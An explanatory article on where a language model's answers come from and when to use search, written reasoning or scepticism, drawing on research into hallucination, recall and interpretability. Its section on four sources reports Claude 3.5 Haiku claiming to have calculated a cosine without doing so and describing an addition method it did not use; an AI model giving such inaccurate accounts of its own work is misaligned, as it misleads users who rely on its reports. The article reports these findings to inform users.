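# Prompting from how language models work: when to use retrieval, ask for reasoning, or distrust a fluent answer

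## Where a language model's answer comes from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model replies to a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole document with a request at the end. It may have recalled its answer from training, read it in text it was given, worked it out in steps, or guessed. Each case calls for a different way of prompting and a different check, and the wording of the reply seldom shows which case applies.

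### How a model comes to write an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb for English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at roughly 75 words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones tend to span several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four.

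Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end. Then the model runs again on the longer sequence. A sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" can continue with "right", "around" or "back". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses this example to explain why the same question can get different answers.

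The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers (over a trillion in the biggest models) that start out random and that training adjusts. The first and longest stage is pretraining. The model works through an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens, and at each position the training program compares the prediction with the token that really follows, then shifts the weights slightly so that this token becomes more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

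Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. The formula has no term for truth. A true statement gains only in so far as the training text makes it predictable.

Many facts end up in a model's weights as a by-product of training. Parametric knowledge is the usual name for what a model can produce from its weights alone, without a search or supplied text. A model can still fail to produce a fact that is in its weights when asked a particular question. Models also reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, so OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of that text can mislead, though it correctly describes the storage format. According to the course slides in UT Austin's *How models are made*, leading models have reproduced the official solution to a programming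 problem when given only the problem's identifier.

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. If it receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?", it continues the passage, because that is what its training prepared it to do, as the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) points out. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using example answers, human or automated judgements of which answer is better, and, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of whether the result is right. This turns the base model into an assistant and also affects whether it guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the opening of a sentence about which sport one Michael Batkin plays. The model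 had no information about any such person. It filled in "pickleball" without the chat format, but replied that it could find no record of him when the chat format was used.

The rest of an answer comes from the context, which is all the text the model has for that answer: instructions, the question, documents, search results and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from training data. A prompt changes the network's internal activity for one run but not its weights, so a user's correction has no lasting effect on the model. When a chat product seems to remember, the software around the model has saved notes and put them back into the context, which van Duijn and colleagues liken to a person consulting a notebook.

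Reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, also takes up context, even when the user never sees it. It may be removed later. Anthropic's documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4.6 describes a system that generally strips out hidden reasoning from earlier turns. If an intermediate result appeared only in the removed reasoning, the model no longer has it when the user asks a follow-up question.

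### Four sources, one kind of prose

In the simplest case, recall, the training text mentioned a fact so often that the weights make the right continuation highly probable. A model can also read the answer from text in its context. Reading relies on attention, the part of the network that moves information between token positions, so a figure on page 30 of a supplied report can appear in the reply. The text may come from the user or from retrieval, which fetches passages from the web or a document store and adds them to the context before the model answers. Grounding means tying each claim in the answer to such a passage.

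A language model can compute an answer that neither its weights nor its context already contains. It can do this inside the network, in written reasoning, or with a tool, such as a short program that the model writes and other software runs. If the weights, context, and computation all fail to supply an answer, any specific answer the model gives is a guess. The model always produces probabilities for the next token, so it will output a plausible name or number unless training has made "I don't know" the likely continuation. People call a false guess a hallucination. Some guesses are right, but that does not make them more trustworthy.

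Answers often mix these sources. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two recalled facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that it also used a more direct shortcut from question to answer. When a supplied document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often ignores the document, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. A guess can also look like a computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku giving the cosine of a large number and claiming to have calculated it, although the researchers' tools showed no trace of any calculation.

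All of this comes out in the same prose because the model produces every token by the same procedure, which doesn't label the source. Spelling and brackets follow regular patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no pattern predicts an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, so a model can state the wrong date in a well-formed sentence. Later experiments inside the network are consistent with this. In July 2026, Anthropic blocked a small set of internal representations that Claude uses for harder reasoning. According to the summary in *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. A fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that the model did anything more demanding to produce it.

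A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation that produced it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, Anthropic found two processes running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard schoolbook method of carrying the one.

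### Why written steps add computation

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers. A longer context increases the total arithmetic because the attention mechanism has more tokens to process, but it does not increase the number of operations that can build on one another. After the last layer, the model must output a token, whether it was asked for the capital of France or the result of a long calculation.

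Suppose 8,000 euros earn 3.7% interest a year for eleven years, compounded annually. The final balance is 8,000 × 1.037¹¹, or 11,930.44 euros. A model that must answer immediately has one pass through its layers to compute the first token of that figure. If it first writes out each year's balance, starting with 8,296.00 and 8,602.95, it gets another pass for every token it writes. Each token is also added to the model's input, so the model can use one year's balance to calculate the next. However, a mistake in year three also becomes part of the input for year four.

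Transformers that write no intermediate steps and use modest numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, according to results surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. If the number of intermediate tokens can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most theorists believe this second class is much larger, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds very little, while a number proportional to the length itself adds a clear new ability, again assuming standard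 conjectures.

These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, but training may never find that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to real trained models a central challenge for the field. Experiments offer some support. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each result feeds the next, as in compound interest. Networks with few layers benefited most. The effect does not depend on words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers designs that add sequential steps inside the network instead.

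### One request, four remedies

A village treasurer might attach an annual report to a prompt and ask a language model four questions. In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? On what date did our village library open? What were staff costs according to this report? How much will 8,000 euros grow to in eleven years at 3.7%, compounded yearly?

| Part of the request | Source of a good answer | Likely failure | Remedy |
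|---|---|---|---|
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | Recall from the weights | Rare for so famous a fact | None needed for ordinary purposes |
| Opening date of the library | A retrieved page, if one exists | A guess in the form of a date | Search, and accept "I don't know" |
| Staff costs | Reading the attached report | A figure from the wrong row or year | Ask for the passage and page, then look |
| Compound interest | Computation | A number of about the right size | Written steps or, better, a calculator or code |

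The remedies are poor substitutes for each other. Asking the model to reason about when the library opened gives it more room to compute but does not supply the date. Reasoning may help the model recall a fact stored in its weights, but a village library's opening date has probably appeared in too few texts to be stored there. A web search for the staff costs could return last year's report or another village's. If the treasurer had asked by what percentage staff costs rose, both remedies would apply, because the model would have to read two figures and then compute the change.

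Asking for all four answers at once creates another risk. The treasurer knows when the Wall fell, can find the staff costs in the report and can check the sum on a phone. Three correct answers in a confident tone make the fourth seem more credible, even though nobody in the conversation can vouch for it.

### From a mechanism to a piece of advice

The advice in the table rests partly on inferring from how models work which prompting habits should help. For instance, a model has a fixed number of layers, so a user should let it write out the steps of any task with many dependent stages. Such an argument can fail even when it describes the model correctly, because the effect may be too small to matter in practice or the developer may have already built in the remedy. Thinking modes, for example, make a model reason before it answers whether or not the user asks it to. Three kinds of evidence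 bear on whether the advice works, and they differ in what they can establish.

One method is to trace a model's internals. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, alter them and observe how the output changes. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. That is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step to answer that prompt. However, the researchers report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their cases existence proofs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses the open question of whether a mechanism found in one model is also present in another. A pattern that researchers can use to steer a model also may not be one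 that the model relies on without intervention. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines this problem in cases where a supplied text conflicts with what is stored in the model's weights.

Controlled tests of behaviour come closer to what a user needs. The experimenter changes only one thing in the prompt, repeats this over many questions and counts the correct answers. This works on any model, including those whose weights are secret. But van Duijn and colleagues warn that a right answer can come from memorised test items as easily as from the ability being tested. Memorisation may have affected SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming skill. According to UT Austin, the benchmark's own co-authors stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after a review found faulty tests and signs that the problems had appeared in models' training data.

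Only observation of deployed systems, through usage logs, complaints and corrections, covers the requests people really make, with their untidy documents and half-stated aims. But observation does not hold other factors constant. A company might find more errors in answers that used web search merely because its staff turn search on for hard questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that, in research on model internals, observation alone establishes an association, and a claim about effects needs an experiment that changes something. They also describe methods that succeed on a researcher's own test set and then fail in deployment, so observation is still needed alongside experiments.

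It seems sensible to use a mechanism to suggest rules, then test whether and where each rule holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives similar advice to scientists who look for natural mechanisms inside models, recommending that these mechanisms suggest hypotheses but not replace empirical validation. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) show that a rule may not hold in every model. They repeated earlier tests of when a model follows its weights over a contradictory text, this time on 31 models. Most of the earlier findings held up, including that larger models rely more on memorised answers. But the finding that models do so more for frequently mentioned places disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on its weights by as much as 80 percentage points.

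## Judging in advance whether the model knows the answer

Before sending a prompt, a user can usually estimate whether the model's parametric knowledge covers the question. The village treasurer could have trusted the year for the Berlin Wall and doubted the date for the library without knowing which model would answer. These questions do most of the work:

| Ask first | The model probably knows | Be suspicious |
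|---|---|---|
| Have many texts repeated the fact? | The capital of Portugal | A villager's date of birth, printed in one obituary |
| Is it older than the knowledge cutoff? | The winner of the 2010 World Cup | The winner of last week's match |
| Do people usually write it in this direction? | Where a famous band played its first gig | Which band played its first gig at a certain club |
| Is it a small detail about a familiar name? | No: Michael Jordan's sport | Yes: the title of one paper by a well-known researcher |

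A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends, so no wording of the prompt can make the model recall later events. Answers about events in the last weeks before the cutoff also deserve some suspicion, since few people had written about those events by then. The other rows need more explanation, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

### Facts that appear once

Even if every sentence in the training text were true, a model that learned to imitate the text would still produce some falsehoods. OpenAI set out the statistical reason in a preprint of September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives the fuller version.

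Their argument links two tasks: writing a valid statement, and telling whether a given statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and label it an error otherwise. Then

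err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is how much the model and the training text differ in the probability they put on the statements above the threshold. The last two terms are usually small. For a question about a date, for example, wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and pretraining keeps δ down because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. So the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

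The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half the test, so an error that the model rates above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2|E|) there, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Valid statements below the threshold also count as mistakes in the test. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must be on errors.

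The extreme case is a birthday that never occurs in the training text, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about all the true ones, for a misclassification rate of 50%. The bound then puts the error rate close to 100%, which is correct because a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

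We can estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text by counting those that appear in it exactly once. For example, the text might contain 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, of which 200 concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else and the other 800 cover 100 famous people, eight times each. If we removed any one of those 200 statements, the remaining 999 wouldn't mention that person's birthday. So the next such statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess the birthdays of new people, so a pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of birthdays.

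The 20% in this example is a share of statements, not of people. The 200 people who appear once are two-thirds of the 300 people here. The errors fall on the people missing from the data, whose number the 200 help to estimate. The model need not make errors about the 200 themselves, since it may have memorised their birthdays. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) includes an idealised program that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random for the rest. Even that program has an error rate close to the share of facts seen once.

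The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples that are the only one for their question, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With N at 1,000 the third term exceeds 2, so the formula guarantees nothing and the example above only illustrates the idea. With 100 million examples, the same 20% share and a δ of zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%.

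The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps predict them. This is a good fit for birthdays but not for a person's native language, which can often be guessed from their name. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors and contains questions in the same proportions in which users will ask them. Kalai and colleagues call that last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

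The result describes models before post-training, so the 20% does not predict how often ChatGPT or Claude will err. "I don't know" counts as a valid reply, so a model that always gives it never errs, but its δ is large. Post-training can move an assistant some way in that direction. The theorem is more useful for ranking questions by risk of error. Country capitals all appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong, while obituaries and the notes of town meetings are full of facts that appear once. A low share of such facts does not guarantee accuracy, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate. Books and articles are mentioned many times, on publication servers and in other people's reference lists, yet models have still invented a great many references.

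Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact occurred. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This shallow slope is consistent with the bound because the models also matched the true distribution less well when more facts appeared only once. Transformers given further training on short biographies showed the same positive relation. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%, which is good evidence that repetition itself matters. But the coefficients varied so much between kinds of model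 that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide. They did not test any leading commercial model.

### Facts that the model has stored but can't recall

A model can also fail on a fact that its training text repeated often, and from the outside this looks the same as never having learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark for telling the two apart. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with thinking on and eight times with thinking off, for a total of about 4.5 million answers.

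One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. A fact is encoded if it is in the model's weights. To test whether this one was, the researchers gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the sentence. In a second version, they put a question after the same passage. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time in either version.

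Recall means that the model can state the fact when simply asked. To test this, the researchers dropped the passage and used four questions, two asking for the bassist and two for the band. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four. The last four of the ten questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them, although thinking recovered a good part of these. Among Google's open Gemma3 models, the version with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop should therefore expect it to have encoded far fewer facts than a leading model.

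The definitions make the gap between encoding and recall look somewhat wider than it is. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once with a helpful passage, but it counts as recalled only if the model succeeds four times without a passage. A hundred words of context may also let a model infer an answer that it never stored, though the researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess and kept thinking off in this part. Comparisons between groups of facts are safer, because the same criteria apply to every group.

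Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. So out of every 100 rare facts, the model recalled about 60 without thinking, had encoded about 35 more that it couldn't reliably recall that way, and lacked only 5 or 6.

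Two 2023 papers, by Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al., showed that language models did badly on rare facts, and researchers usually concluded that the models had not stored them. The Gemma3 results suggest that this may have been right for the models of the time, and it still fits small ones. When a leading model now misses a fact from Wikipedia, it more likely stored the fact but failed to recall it, so asking again with thinking on, or with the question reversed, has some chance of working.

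However, all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text, and page views are only a rough stand-in for how often a fact appeared in that text. Results from even little-read Wikipedia pages may not apply to details as obscure as those in a village council's minutes, for which the theorem about facts seen once is a better guide. The model is therefore less likely to have learned a rare fact than a common one, and less likely to recall it if it has.

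### Questions that run backwards

A model may answer a question correctly when it follows the order of the source text but fail when the question reverses that order. For example, an article about the band Oasis names the band first and then the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where it played its first gig. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" follows that order, while a question that starts from the Boardwalk and asks for the band reverses it. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the text and 74% when the question reversed it. Calderon and colleagues found lower recall for reverse questions in 12 of their 13 models.

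Next-token prediction may explain why. Each time "Boardwalk" follows "Oasis" in the training text, training makes "Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis" but doesn't directly do the reverse. Berglund and colleagues named this effect the reversal curse after finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer what B is. An obvious interpretation was that the model had learned the link in only one direction.

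When the right answer was one of four options, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer. That conclusion may be premature, because the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. The options put the word "Oasis" into the context, and the model could then use the forward link from "Oasis" to check whether the Boardwalk fits.

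The advice is much the same under either explanation. If possible, it is better to name the thing an encyclopedia article would be about and ask for the detail. A user who wants to know which band started at the Boardwalk, and has a few candidates in mind, can ask where each played first. This should help if the model has stored the fact, though the model may also confirm a wrong candidate too readily. Conversational phrasing did as well as phrasing close to the article's own, with no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

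### Familiar names and invented details

The Anthropic researchers who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about the unknown Michael Batkin also traced how it came to refuse. Patterns of activity that stand for "can't answer" are on by default whenever a user talks to the assistant. Batkin's name activates patterns for "unknown name", which strengthen the "can't answer" patterns. Michael Jordan's name activates patterns specific to him, which in turn activate others that stand for a known person and a known answer. These suppress the "can't answer" patterns, and the model replies "Basketball".

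A familiar name can be enough to switch off the refusal, even when the question is about a detail the model doesn't have. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. In the Karpathy case, some of the patterns for a known person were weakly active, and the model declined when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough. Activating the same patterns for Batkin had the opposite effect, and the model assigned him a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

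The interventions had to be far stronger than normal activity, and turning on "unknown name" for Michael Jordan was not enough to make the model decline, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation. Still, it accounts for the familiar mistake of describing a celebrity's career correctly and then inventing the name of a school.

Work on other models supports the general picture. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The researchers sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could state facts about them, then searched its activity for patterns that occurred almost only with one group. One pattern responded to known names, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men".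 When the researchers strengthened the pattern for known names, the model gave Wilson Brown a date of birth, 1 August 1994. Strengthening the pattern for unknown names made the smaller model refuse almost every question about unknown names, and it could also refuse to say where LeBron James was born. The patterns also appeared in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, though their effect on refusals was weaker there and in the larger Gemma 2.

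Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns in the base model, before the training that teaches an assistant to decline, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. They also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and these tended to activate the pattern for unknown names. A new name may therefore give a model some signal that it lacks the relevant knowledge. New facts about familiar names are riskier. If someone asks who coaches a famous football club this season, the club's name is familiar, and the model may give last year's coach without hesitation. This is an inference from the circuit, not a measured result, but it is a good reason to check dates most carefully for well-known subjects.

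Newer models have similar signals but don't always use them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve open models with at most 14 billion weights on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, activity just before the answer distinguished real names from invented ones. Only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer on its own. Adjusting its familiarity signal in one direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and adjusting it in the other lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B also had the signal, but it confidently made up answers about obscure names. Even for the most-viewed tenth of the names, only 16% of its answers were correct.

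How often a name appears in training also depends on the languages of the training text. In models with extra training on Polish, the signal grew stronger with a name's popularity on Polish Wikipedia, but in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 it hardly changed. A user judging whether many texts have repeated a fact should therefore consider which texts the model is likely to have learned from. A name well known in Poland may appear only rarely in training text that includes little Polish.

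None of these experiments examined the internals of a leading 2026 model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and the open models are far smaller than the ones behind the main chat products. Researchers have found the familiarity signal in several model families from different developers, so larger models probably have one too. But what a model does with the signal depends on post-training, which differs between products and changes with each version.

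Users can't count on a model to decline when they ask about an unfamiliar term. On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and none of them searched the web. All three gave specific but wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Most models decline more often when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. Without one, users have to judge for themselves whether the model is likely to know the answer, preferably before they see a plausible one.

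## Deciding when to have the model search

When a model probably doesn't know a fact, it makes sense to have it search the web. The main chat products can start a search on their own, so the user mostly has to decide when to override them. Searching is almost always right for today's news. But retrieved text can also replace a correct answer that the model would have recalled, and how often this happens depends on the model and the question.

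### How a chat product decides to search

A language model can't open a web page by itself, but if the provider has connected a search tool, the model can write a search request instead of an answer. Other software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then answers or writes another request. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the model normally chooses whether to search based on the prompt, although one of the company's search models always searches first.

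Whether a model searches depends on its training and on the provider's system prompt, instructions that the provider places at the start of the context and that users normally don't see. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines copies of OpenAI's search instructions that outsiders extracted and published. The instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, a model from March 2026, list nine reasons to search, including changing prices, unfamiliar terms, costly purchases and medical or legal questions. OpenAI told o4-mini, an older model, to err on the side of searching too much. Claude's users can't read the equivalent instructions, because Anthropic's *System prompts* contains only a version for some chats with search turned off.

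To test how much the instructions matter, Amani and colleagues swapped the search instructions of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.3-chat and ran the same 1,000 prompts again. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. The instructions affected how often the models searched, but most of the gap between the models remained after the swap, so it probably comes from their training.

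Users can make a model search or keep it from searching. Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* recommends writing "Search the web" in the prompt to make sure Claude searches, and a prompt can also tell Claude not to. Some versions of the Claude app have a search switch in the "+" menu, but the newest interface doesn't. In ChatGPT, users can pick Search from the tools menu before sending a question. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, they can sometimes also regenerate an existing answer with web results. Where a switch exists, turning it off removes the search tool, so it prevents searches more reliably than an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow.

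It is worth checking whether the model searched. Claude shows an indicator while it searches, and ChatGPT's answers from the web may include citations or a Sources button. Without any sign of a search, the user should assume the answer came from the model's weights, even if it sounds up to date.

### One set of prompts, four search habits

A September 2026 study by Amani and colleagues draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its turns and Claude in under 3%, and the share rose over time. Questions about travel, weather and shopping led to many searches, while programming and mathematics led to few.

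People bring different questions to different products, so these records can't show which model is more likely to search when given the same prompt. The researchers therefore took 1,000 opening prompts from the ChatGPT conversations and ran them on four models through their APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. The researchers chose 500 of the prompts because they had originally led to a search, so these rates don't reflect everyday use.

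For the prompts on which a model had searched, the researchers also collected answers with search turned off. Another language model acted as an automated judge and rated the factuality of each answer from 1 to 5:

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Rating with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
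| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

The first two rows cover different sets of prompts, which may explain why search appears to help GPT-5.3-chat and harm Claude. GPT-5.3-chat searched for few prompts and did badly on those without search, so it had a lot to gain. Claude's 825 prompts include hundreds that GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching, and many of those probably needed no search. Search also raised Claude's completeness rating from 3.30 to 3.47, while its relevance rating fell from 3.85 to 3.72.

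All four models scored highest on the prompts for which they chose not to search. Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. This is only partial evidence, because those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers did not also run them with search on, which might have improved some of the answers.

The automated judge also limits how much these ratings can show. Its prompt contained the question and the answer but no reference answer. Three people rated 30 of the answers as a check, and the judge came within one point of their median factuality rating in 67% of cases. Coming within one point is a loose test, because every difference between search on and search off in the table is less than 0.7 points. The three people were usually within a point of each other, but they scored only 0.005 on a measure of agreement where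 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors but not a consistent bias in the judge. GPT-5.3-chat's gain of 0.69 is large enough to take seriously, but Claude's loss of 0.12 is weak evidence that search made its answers less accurate.

A model that searches before answering still makes claims that don't come from the pages it cites. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each one against the pages the search returned. Depending on the product, 14 to 53% of claims were supported only by pages the answer didn't cite. At least another 15 to 20% had no support in any of the pages. In ChatGPT's answers, claims from uncited pages scored 3.33 for factuality, close to the 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation, so the main problem with claims from uncited pages is that readers can't trace them. The unsupported claims scored only 2.84.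 They probably came from the model's weights, and a user should trust them no more than an answer given without a search.

### News from the same day

Search matters most when the training data can't contain the answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, they asked six search-enabled chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC stories from the same day. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6% correct. Three other models exceeded 90%, and GPT-5 reached 85%.

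The researchers then turned search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Error rates rose by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4 went from 0.8 to 12.2 errors a day on 25 questions.

Without search, the models answered 51 to 61% of the questions correctly, although the events had happened after their knowledge cutoffs. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would have scored 20%, and the models could use what they knew about the people and conflicts in the news to rule out some wrong options. People usually ask chatbots questions without listing possible answers, so a model without search would probably do worse in ordinary use. Accuracy with search would also be lower. In a one-day check, it fell from 87% to about 71% when the researchers removed the options.

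Most of the remaining errors came from the search. In 39% of them, the models failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% they found a source on the same topic with different details. They misread the right source in only 3%. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the models answered from English-language pages that put the figure at 10 to 12%.

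Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. Village-level incidents and details of local administration caused many of the failures. Local facts are among those a model is least likely to have in its weights, so searching for them is still the right choice, but users should expect it to fail more often than for national news. The BBC is unusually well indexed, so questions about smaller outlets' stories would probably be harder.

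Search gave little protection against mistakes in the question. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions and gave them to four of the models with search on. One question asked who was in a group of six avalanche survivors, when the description in the article was of the nine victims. Accuracy was between 88 and 96% on normal questions, but on the altered ones it fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. The models often accepted the false detail and looked for material that fitted it. The researchers designed these errors to mislead, so ordinary slips may do less damage. Still, a user who isn't sure of a detail may do better to leave it out and ask what happened.

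### Questions that no page answers

A search can make an answer worse when the web has plenty of material on the topic but not the answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers had calculated the correct values from raw survey data, and published sources did not contain them word for word.

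In a small additional experiment, the researchers gave four models access to search and tested them on 25 questions from each of four datasets. Search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but the comparison covered only 32 questions and the drop was not statistically significant.

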